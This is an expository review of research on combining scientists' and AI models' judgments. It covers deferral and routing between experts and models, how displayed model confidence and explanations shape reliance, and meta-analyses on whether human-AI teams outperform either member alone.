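The average beat both the classifier and the volunteers at every rate, which is complementarity. But these figures cover only images that passed the classifier's cut, because the volunteers never saw the rest. When the team lowered the cut to 0.3 for one week, the volunteers found a supernova that the usual cut would have discarded. The classifier had scored it at 0.39, while all the volunteers had marked it as real.

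A more recent system works with far fewer people. *The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant* (Stevance, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes software that screens alerts from the ATLAS sky survey before astronomers see them. According to the University of Oxford (2025), astronomers previously had to spend several hours a day checking 200 to 400 candidates by hand. The university quotes Stevance as saying that 15,000 examples and a laptop were enough to train the software. Citing the university's announcement, heise online's *More time for research* reports that over a year the software reduced the number of images people had to check by 85% and missed less than 0.08% of real signals.

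All these systems sort existing images, and experts can usually check the answer by looking. A laboratory that forecasts experiments has far fewer cases and spends much more to find out each correct answer, so it can't expect to tune a selector as finely.

### Deferral with language models

Language models need much less training data for this kind of sorting than specialised image classifiers, which require large sets of labelled images. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave 15 annotated examples from each of three telescopes to Google's Gemini and asked it to separate real events from image faults. Its accuracy averaged 93%, while specialised classifiers commonly exceed 98%.

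Gemini also rated the coherence of its own explanations from 0 to 5, and its wrong answers tended to get low ratings. Stoppa and colleagues reviewed low-rated cases from one telescope, added a few of them to the examples and ran the model again. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to about 96.7%. The ratings can therefore help people find errors, but the gain came from better examples, so it doesn't measure how accurate a team would be if people answered the low-rated cases themselves.

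*Fail Fast, or Ask* puts a fast model before a slower reasoning model and a human expert after both. The fast model reduced waiting time by up to 38% and computing cost by up to 46%, and the system remained good at picking out the questions it could answer reliably. But the study assumes the expert is never wrong, which is false for forecasts of new results. With an infallible expert at 1 per question, the laboratory in the costed example would never need to run an experiment.

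An AI system doing research tasks could also decide when to consult a person. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that passes a decision to a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. They also tested whether models can identify when a project needs an adviser's review. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model, chose the correct level out of three in 30% of 50 cases, slightly worse than guessing. A much smaller model trained on the benchmark got all 50 right.

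That contrast probably exaggerates the general model's weakness. Fixed rules generated both the cases and the correct answers, so the small model could learn the rules. In a check on an earlier version, another model working without the answers agreed with the rules in only 15 of 60 cases, which suggests that the rules' answers are not obvious. Still, a laboratory has little reason to ask a model whether it needs help when it can compute a threshold from past results.

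### Letting the expert do the routing

In nearly all of this work, software decides whether a scientist or a model makes each prediction, but an expert could decide instead. Before anyone sees the model's answer, she could rate whether each question's result is predictable without an experiment. The laboratory would then run experiments on the unpredictable questions and rely on the model for the rest.

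Suppose a model is right on 70% of 100 questions and its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. At the prices above, the laboratory's cheapest option without the expert is to run all 100 experiments, for 500. Suppose the expert can pick out 50 questions on which the model is right 90% of the time, leaving 50 on which it is right half the time. If each rating costs 0.2, the laboratory pays 20 for the ratings, 100 for errors on the predictable half and 250 for experiments on the rest, a total of 370.

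This works only if her ratings predict when the *model* is right. An expert may know which results she could predict herself but not which ones the model could, particularly if the model draws on literature she hasn't read. The laboratory can check this by computing the AUROC of her ratings against whether the model's past answers were correct. She also has to read every question, which takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

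Routing assigns each case to the expert or the model before the expert sees the model's answer. Mozannar and Sontag say that research on AI-assisted decisions usually studies how experts accept or reject an answer they have already seen. An expert who sees the model's answer first may be persuaded by it.

### Where delegation goes wrong

A laboratory rarely has many examples of its expert's answers, and the ones it needs are on questions the model finds hard. If she has answered 20 such questions and got 16 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. In the example, the expected loss from relying on her opinion is 9.4 at 58% accuracy and 2.6 at 92%, so 20 answers are too few to decide whether to ask her or run the experiment. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes the need for large records of experts' behaviour as a significant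 practical barrier. Its method builds a profile of each expert from a few decisions and uses it to generate artificial training answers. These can be only as good as the profile, so a selector with one or two numbers to fit is safer for a small laboratory.

Experts also differ. A selector that learned from a senior electrophysiologist will send the wrong questions to a new postdoc. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives a theory of how to choose among several experts but leaves experts new to the system, and missing expert answers, to future work. Keeping a record of each person's performance helps. When Wright and colleagues weighted the Supernova Hunters volunteers by their past performance, the volunteers' misses at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 73.9% to 66.6%. When the volunteers' judgments were combined with the classifier's, the weighting reduced misses from 58.7% to 54.5%.

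A selector can choose wrongly when it lacks information that the expert has, as in the earlier example of familiar mouse strains. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this does harm only when the missing information would change who should answer. If the model is right 75% of the time and the expert's accuracy varies between 80% and 95% because of factors missing from the selector's data, the selector should still choose the expert. When the missing information does matter, a simple remedy is to let the expert claim questions. She reads a list of topics, without the model's answers, and marks those on which she has unpublished data or long experience.

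An expert's accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A similar fall in overall accuracy would take an expert below the 80% line in the costed example. Mou and colleagues let $p_H$ vary with time as well as with the question, and their selector also uses whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right. It beat selectors that ignore time on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. In a laboratory, the outcome may arrive months after the forecast, too late for the selector to detect that the expert was tired that morning. Limiting the number of forecasts per sitting is simpler. Experts' time can also run short when a system defers too much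 at once, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem for language models.

The method of Mou and colleagues relies on the questions staying the same, but research questions change. The Supernova Hunters classifier was trained on images from 2013 and 2014 and sorted new ones in 2016. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed about 21% of the real objects in its test images and 60% of those in the first live images. Part of the gap is probably because the live figures left out the easy fakes that the classifier had already discarded. But the training images were also mostly of faint objects, and the classifier often got bright ones wrong.

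The laboratory can miss such a change because nobody checks the model predictions it accepts. If the model becomes less reliable on a topic while its confidence stays high, the selector keeps accepting its predictions. To catch this, the laboratory can run the experiment for a random one in twenty of the accepted predictions, which adds at most 0.25 to their average cost in the example. It should also occasionally give the expert a question that the selector would have kept for the model, to find out whether she has become the better judge of that topic.

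## Showing the model's confidence to a researcher who decides

Combination and delegation use a formula, fixed in advance, to set how much the model's confidence counts. Under advice, a laboratory can start without any past data, but the researcher has to judge for herself, on every question, how much weight to give the model's confidence.

Suppose a toxicologist is 65% sure that a compound will damage liver cells, and the model predicts with 80% confidence that it won't. If both numbers are accurate and the errors are independent, the model's odds of 4 to 1 outweigh her 1.9 to 1, and she should switch to its answer. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, its odds are 1.5 to 1 and she should keep her own answer. She usually doesn't know how accurate either she or the model is at these confidence levels.

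People can wrongly follow a model or wrongly overrule it. In the clinical studies described earlier in which the AI beat the team, doctors kept about 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but also around 60% of their wrong answers when it was right. At those rates, a team of the 80% model and the 70% expert, with independent errors, would score 77.5%, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the model alone. For the team to pass 80%, the expert would have to give up just over half of her wrong answers when the model was right, instead of 40%.

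### Five advisers for one task

Li and Steyvers tested how much a good confidence signal helps people who decide for themselves. Their 110 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, each watched 100 three-second animations of dots in four colours. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. For each animation, participants named the most common colour, rated their confidence, saw an adviser's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer before learning the correct one.

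Each participant had one of five advisers. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination, measured by AUROC. The fifth was right 55% of the time but had excellent discrimination.

Li and Steyvers also derived the best accuracy that such a person could reach. Let $c$ be her chance of being right, the same on every question, and $\theta$ the adviser's. Let $s$ be the gap between the adviser's average confidence when right and when wrong, divided by the spread, with confidence written as log odds. The best team accuracy is

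$$c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+s)\bigr]+\theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\text{logit}(c)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{s}-\frac{s}{2}$$

The first term covers the questions where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers those where she follows the adviser and the adviser is right. The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Best by the formula |
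|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People used the confidence numbers well, and every group came within about four points of the formula. The formula somewhat underestimates the best possible result because it treats all of a person's own answers as equally reliable, which is probably why the first group slightly exceeded it.

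Better discrimination also made complementarity more likely. Li and Steyvers counted a participant as a success if her final accuracy beat both the adviser's and her own before advice. The regression coefficient was 3.95 per unit of AUROC (standard error 1.32), so the odds of success were about seven times as high with the best signal as with the useless one. The gain over the better of these two accuracies grew by 0.20 per unit of AUROC (standard error 0.04), or about 10 percentage points from the useless signal to the best one.

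A laboratory should expect less. The token probabilities in Kumaran's experiment had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, so the adviser with an AUROC of 0.76 is the realistic one. Its users scored 3 points higher than it did, but with about 22 people in the group and a standard deviation of 9 points, that difference could be due to chance. Li and Steyvers also set the adviser's accuracy and confidence themselves, so its errors probably had little to do with which animations people found hard. A language model and a scientist who have read the same papers will make more of the same errors.

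### What readers take from an explanation

Most people who consult a language model see no confidence score, so they judge from the wording how far to trust its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely this trust matches the model's own confidence. They showed 301 people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the model's token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

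| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could tell them apart only a little better than by guessing. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Those who thought they knew the subject were no better at spotting errors. The models are old, and newer ones may write differently, but a laboratory that gives its scientists only a model's prose should assume that much of the information in the model's confidence is lost.

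Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also produce whatever text best fits that answer, even if its confidence was low beforehand.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A scientist who asks a model to justify a forecast at length may therefore become more confident in the forecast without being better able to judge whether it is right.

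The wording strongly affected readers' ratings, which were highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure" with all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's token probabilities, to simulate a system that matches the two. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. Matching the phrase to the model's confidence did not change their accuracy. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of the questions, while the model would have been right on 39%. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't have better ones. Scientists working in their own field should have a better answer more often, but this experiment can't show how much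 they would gain from it.

Prompting a model to sound unsure can also make it give false reasons for doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Such reasons can mislead a researcher, so it is safer to compute the confidence separately and print it beside the explanation than to ask the model for an explanation that sounds unsure.

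Explanations also raise trust in wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. It cites another in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with the same score. A researcher can't tell from any confidence signal which three of ten predictions at 70% are wrong, so she needs evidence of her own.

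### When exaggerated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that uncalibrated confidence can serve people better than calibrated confidence, even though calibrated numbers should serve them best if they read confidence as a probability. Participants dated paintings, recognised American cities from photographs, detected sarcasm in online comments and guessed from census data whether a person had a high income. They answered by moving a slider, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. They believed the advice came from an AI, but it was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated.

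About half the time, participants didn't move the slider after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to this behaviour and used it to choose a distortion. If $p$ is the true confidence in the advised answer, the participant saw $\hat p$, where

$$\text{logit}(\hat p)=\alpha\cdot\text{logit}(p)+\beta$$

This has the same form as Platt scaling, but they chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make people's final answers as good as possible rather than to make the number accurate. The formula changes only the confidence, never the advised answer. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

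People who saw the distorted confidence did better on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, the distortion raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. With the American data included, the overall difference had a *p*-value of 0.009.

Exaggerating the advice's confidence helped because the advice was right on 78–90% of the questions and unaided people on 64–73%, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would help. The gains were larger on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. These gains are evidence of augmentation, but they don't show that people with exaggerated advice beat the advice alone. A scientist who is better than the model would do worse if pushed towards its answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues state that their method is not ready for practical use and can mislead people. They also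 gave no feedback, so participants had little chance to notice that the "96%" answers were often wrong.

Exaggerated confidence can also do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people accepted too much advice from an overconfident AI and too little from an underconfident one, and in both cases the collaboration went worse than with a calibrated AI. They struggled to notice the miscalibration and trusted all three AIs about equally. Whether inflated confidence helps or hurts probably depends on how much better the adviser is than the person, and on whether the person tends to ignore its advice. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a study by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated.

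A laboratory has no good reason to distort the model's confidence when showing it to scientists. If the model is so much better than the scientists that they should nearly always follow it, the laboratory can openly let the model decide and get the same result.

### Calibration relative to the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a different explanation of why calibrated confidence can help less than expected. They assume that a rational person becomes more inclined to choose yes whenever the model's confidence in yes, or her own, rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who decides this way can make the best decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence tracks the truth.

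A hypothetical set of 200 experiments shows how this happens. For each one, the researcher leans towards yes or no, and the model gives yes a probability of either 40% or 70%.

| She leans towards | Model's probability of yes | Experiments | Answer is yes | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 100 | 20 | No |
| No | 70% | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| Yes | 40% | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Yes | 70% | 20 | 8 | No |

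The model is calibrated. The answer is yes in 60 of the 150 experiments where it gives yes a 40% chance, and in 35 of the 50 where it gives yes a 70% chance. The researcher's leanings are also informative, since the answer is yes in 69% of the experiments where she leans towards yes and 36% of those where she leans towards no. But in the 20 experiments where she and the model both favour yes, the answer is usually no. This could happen if those experiments test a fashionable hypothesis that the published literature overstates.

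The best answers in the table are right 159 times. To get that score, when she leans towards yes, she would have to say yes if the model gives 40% but no if it gives a higher probability. A sensible person wouldn't do this without being told. If she says yes in both cases, she is right 155 times.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence *aligned* with a person's if the chance of yes never falls when either confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The largest violation is the maximum alignment error:

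$$\text{MAE}=\max_{h\le h',\;a\le a'}\bigl[P(\text{yes}\mid a,h)-P(\text{yes}\mid a',h')\bigr]$$

where $a$ and $h$ are the model's and the person's confidence in yes. In the example it is 0.5, the fall from 90% to 40% between the second and fourth rows. If there is no violation, a person can reach the best possible accuracy by reacting to the numbers in the natural way. With an alignment error of $\alpha$, their theorem guarantees a way of doing so that loses at most $2.5\alpha$ in accuracy. This is a loose guarantee, since an error of 0.2 would allow a loss of 50 points.

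The remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the researcher's confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the laboratory would show her 20% or 90% when she leans towards no, and 80% or 40% when she leans towards yes. She could then answer yes whenever the number is above 50% and be right 159 times.

The laboratory must therefore record the researcher's confidence before it can choose which number to show, and it needs past cases for every pairing of her confidence with the model's. The displayed number already includes her opinion, so if she averages it with her own view, she counts that view twice. She should follow the number unless she knows something that her stated confidence left out. The arrangement is then close to combination, except that she can still say no.

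Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first compared their theory with existing data on 471 Americans doing the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Advice improved people's judgments on every task, but people with advice beat the adviser only on the city photographs, where the alignment error was smallest. On paintings, the AUROC for telling one answer from the other was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with advice and 0.87 for the adviser. The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise treating their conclusions with caution.

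In a later experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each player saw 21 of the cards, stated her guess and confidence, saw the AI's probability of red, and could then change her mind. Three groups of about 100 played with the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the experimenters directly varied its alignment with the players by skewing which cards each group saw.

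When a player's first guess was not the best one, the two groups with better alignment ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. That is a large difference, but the people compared saw different samples of cards, and the analysis accounts for this only by separating good first guesses from bad ones.

A fourth group gives a cleaner test. Its members saw the same skewed cards as the group with the worst alignment, but the AI's confidence numbers had been adjusted by multicalibration, using data from about 260 other players who each played 24 rounds. This cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not their first guess had been right, though the evidence for this was strong only when the first guess had been right.

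So changing the number on the screen, which is all a laboratory can do, took a lot of data and brought only a small gain. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer calibration to bring a larger one. But they calculated the best score a rational player could have reached, and it was nearly the same in all the groups. Most of the difference between the groups must therefore have come from how people used the numbers, not from the limit the theorem describes.

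### Designing the display

Asking for the researcher's answer first gives the laboratory an independent judgment to combine with the model's, and lets it count how often she overrides the model. It also protects her confidence rating, which may move towards the model's confidence once she has seen it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studies this drift, which it calls "confidence alignment", and warns that poorly calibrated self-confidence can in turn lead people to rely on AI in the wrong cases.

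It is less clear whether asking first improves the final decision. People answered first in the dot, slider and card experiments and in the clinical studies with doctors, but none of these experiments compared the two orders. People can also end up defending their first answer. In the skin-cancer screening task of *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), how much people relied on the AI depended on what they had decided before seeing its prediction.

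In that experiment, showing people a calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself. They adjusted their reliance better when they saw it as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10 cases like this one", and this format also reduced their tendency to favour their first decision. Steyvers and colleagues found that verbal phrases convey an order, but three phrases can distinguish only three levels of confidence, so a scientist who wants to compare the model's 70% with her own 80% needs numbers.

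The display can also mark individual words, claims or whole answers as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared these options. Marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more. Marking the relations between items in the answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, although they agreed with the AI no more often. A laboratory would want more checking, because an uncertainty mark is meant to send the scientist to the original paper. One confidence value for the whole forecast avoids both effects, though it did lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

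General warnings that models make mistakes are a poor substitute for showing the model's confidence, because a researcher who reads one still doesn't know whether a particular forecast is wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people seeking health information, in which descriptions of the risks lowered trust in language models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them.

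Scientists may respond differently from the people in these experiments. Li and Steyvers, Steyvers and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (for their card game) all recruited members of the public online. Most of these people lacked the specialist knowledge that the exam questions required, and the other tasks needed little or no training. The clinical studies show that doctors can underuse an accurate adviser, but they compared teams with their individual members rather than comparing different displays. A scientist has more knowledge to help her correct a model, and more reason to defend her own view. She may also be more used to probabilities, and in the skin-cancer experiment this familiarity influenced how people worked with an AI.

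Feedback is the hardest feature of these experiments to reproduce in research work. In the dot and card experiments, participants learned the right answer within seconds and could work out how far to trust the adviser's numbers. A scientist may wait months for a result, and by then her laboratory may have changed its model. The laboratory can instead give her practice by having her forecast 30 or 40 finished experiments that neither she nor the model has read about, and showing her the outcome after each.

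The display can then show the model's record next to its confidence, for example "at this level, 28 of 40 earlier predictions were right". This gives the researcher both the frequency format and the feedback. It also shows how few predictions the record covers. Getting 28 out of 40 right is consistent with a true accuracy from about 55% to 82%, so she has good reason to keep her own answer when she has seen the pilot data and the model wasn't given it.

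## Measuring whether real teams outperform people or AI alone

A trial of complementarity needs three scores on the same tasks: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the team's.

### A trial with three groups

Suppose a laboratory has 200 finished but unpublished experiments and two scientists who don't know the results. Before the trial starts, it records the model's prediction for every experiment to get the AI-alone score. It then splits the experiments randomly in half. The first scientist predicts one half alone and the other half with the model's advice, and the second scientist does the reverse. Every experiment then has a prediction from a scientist alone, from the model alone and from a team. If each scientist alternates between short blocks of solo and advised predictions, practice and tiredness affect both about equally.

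Many experiments leave out how well the AI does alone. Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, show how misleading that can be. In these experiments, people judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds, with and without an AI's predictions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus people | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
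| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The hotel reviews are a failure because participants would have scored 73% by agreeing with the AI every time, but without the AI-alone column they would look like the greater success. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that in many studies, people did better with an AI mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were.

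Scoring the AI alone takes almost no extra work when the AI gives a complete answer, since the team's trial already produces those answers. It takes more work when people use a chatbot to write or analyse something, because the experimenters must then decide how to prompt the AI when it works alone. A weak prompt would make the team look better than it is.

Choosing the better member after seeing the scores slightly biases the comparison against the team. If a scientist and a model are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the higher of their two scores on 100 questions will average about 77.4% by chance. A team that is also right 75% of the time will then appear about 2.4 points worse on average. With 400 questions the bias falls to about 1.2 points, and a laboratory can avoid it by using earlier results to decide which member is better.

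Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that a yes-or-no label of complementarity does not distinguish a negligible gain from a large one and ignores the resources it required. A team can also gain overall while doing worse on some group of cases. A trial should therefore report the size of the gain with its uncertainty, the results for each kind of question, and the hours the scientists spent.

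### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, pooling results only from experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers contained 106 qualifying experiments, which provided 370 comparisons between a team and its members.

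The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

$$g = J\cdot\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}}-\bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s},\qquad J\approx 1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $J$ corrects a small upward bias in experiments with few participants. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and teams average 76.4, *g* is about 0.64. The average team then scores higher than about 74% of people working alone. If the standard deviation were 5, the same *g* would correspond to a gain of only 3.2 points, so *g* alone does not determine the gain in accuracy.

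Measured against people alone, the pooled *g* was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is clear evidence of augmentation. Against the better member, it was negative:

| Experiments | *g* against the better member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
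| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results from one member working alone. Teams outperformed both members when the human was the stronger one, but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger. In the second case they still beat the human by 0.74, which put their performance a little over halfway between the human's and the AI's.

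In decision tasks, participants chose from fixed options, as a scientist does when she predicts whether a drug will work. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 comparisons.

Whether the AI showed its confidence made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that displaying a confidence score is enough to make a team succeed. But this comparison is between experiments with different tasks and confidence signals of unknown quality, so we can infer little from it about what a signal with good discrimination could do.

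In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is almost entirely about AI advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their pooled *g* was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a substantial loss or a large gain.

The overall loss does not depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed each experiment in turn, *g* stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found signs that journals favour studies in which the team beats the human, so the figure of 0.64 may be somewhat too high. They found no such signs for comparisons between the team and its better member.

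The average is still a poor guide to any particular laboratory, because about 98% of the variation between the results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

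### The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI

The same three researchers have since tested whether the result holds for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The researchers set the rules for including papers before running it, and the results below come from the 26 October 2026 run.

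The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then added the papers that each qualifying paper cited and the papers that cited it, which produced 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and include a comparison with people working alone, but it did not need an AI-alone score.

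| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| *g* against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Comparisons behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| *g* against the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind it | 370 | 171 |

The same pattern appears in an almost entirely new set of studies. The difference of 0.12 between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error, so the larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teams have got worse. Eight of the 54 experiments behind the newer estimate had unusually extreme results. Without them, the loss shrinks to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

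Fewer than one comparison in ten included an AI-alone score. Experimenters who measured the AI alone may have picked different tasks from those who didn't, so the −0.35 might not apply to the other experiments. Peer review also takes time, so many of the models in these studies are probably at least one generation old.

The automated method adds errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, do the same with its own random samples. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or group size in 30 papers. Because the samples are small, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. A random sample of 30 abstracts would contain only about five that the agents had kept, so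 it can't show precisely how often they reject a suitable paper. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for conditions under which teams do better. Teams gained more over people alone when the AI was the stronger member, as in 2024. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, teams did better relative to both people alone (*p* = 0.005) and the better member (*p* = 0.031). Teams also gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). The analysis tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so these results are ideas to test in new experiments. The result for divided tasks is the most relevant to a laboratory because delegation also divides the work, but delegation gives each member different questions rather than different parts of one task.

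The paper has no separate estimate for research tasks. Forecasting an experiment is closest to its decision tasks, on which AI alone significantly outperformed people. Writing a research plan is closer to its creation tasks, on which people and AI performed more similarly. Forecasting could therefore easily fall into the group of tasks where AI is stronger, and in 2024 teams in that group fell furthest short of their better member working alone.

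### Why live teams lose while combined judgments win

Yáñez and colleagues found that a statistical rule combining neuroscientists' judgments with models' did better than the models alone, even though the models were more accurate than the neuroscientists. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that combining physicians' diagnoses with those of language models was more accurate than using either alone. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that a person paired with an image classifier can outperform a combination of classifiers that are each better than the person.

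These gains don't contradict the meta-analyses. A fitted rule weights the human's and the model's judgments by their past accuracy. If the model was right in most past disagreements, the rule will usually choose the model's judgment. It could even give the human's judgment no weight, so on new cases that resemble the old ones it should rarely do much worse than the better of the two. A person who takes advice from an AI lacks this protection, because she usually doesn't know how often the AI has been right when it disagreed with her.

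Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested part of this explanation. They compared AI advice with a method that keeps the judgments separate. A person and an AI each judge a case, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers reused ten datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. They calculated how the method would have done by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI.

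The separate judgments beat advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the two methods settle disagreements differently. In 100 average cases, the first person and the AI disagreed on about 34. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. The table shows how many of the 34 each method gets right, calculated from the rates that Berger and colleagues report. The first and last rows add two simple rules for comparison.

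| How the disagreement ends | Right, of the 21 where AI is right | Right, of the 13 where the person is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person always keeps her answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person sees the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

When correct AI advice contradicted their view, people adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. People who saw the advice were better at resisting the AI's errors, but those errors were less common.

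The last two rows are equal, so on these rounded averages, bringing in a second person did no better than following the AI. Separate judgments did better than advice, but the result does not show general complementarity. On individual datasets, the method narrowed the gap where advice had done worse than the AI and widened the lead where advice had done better.

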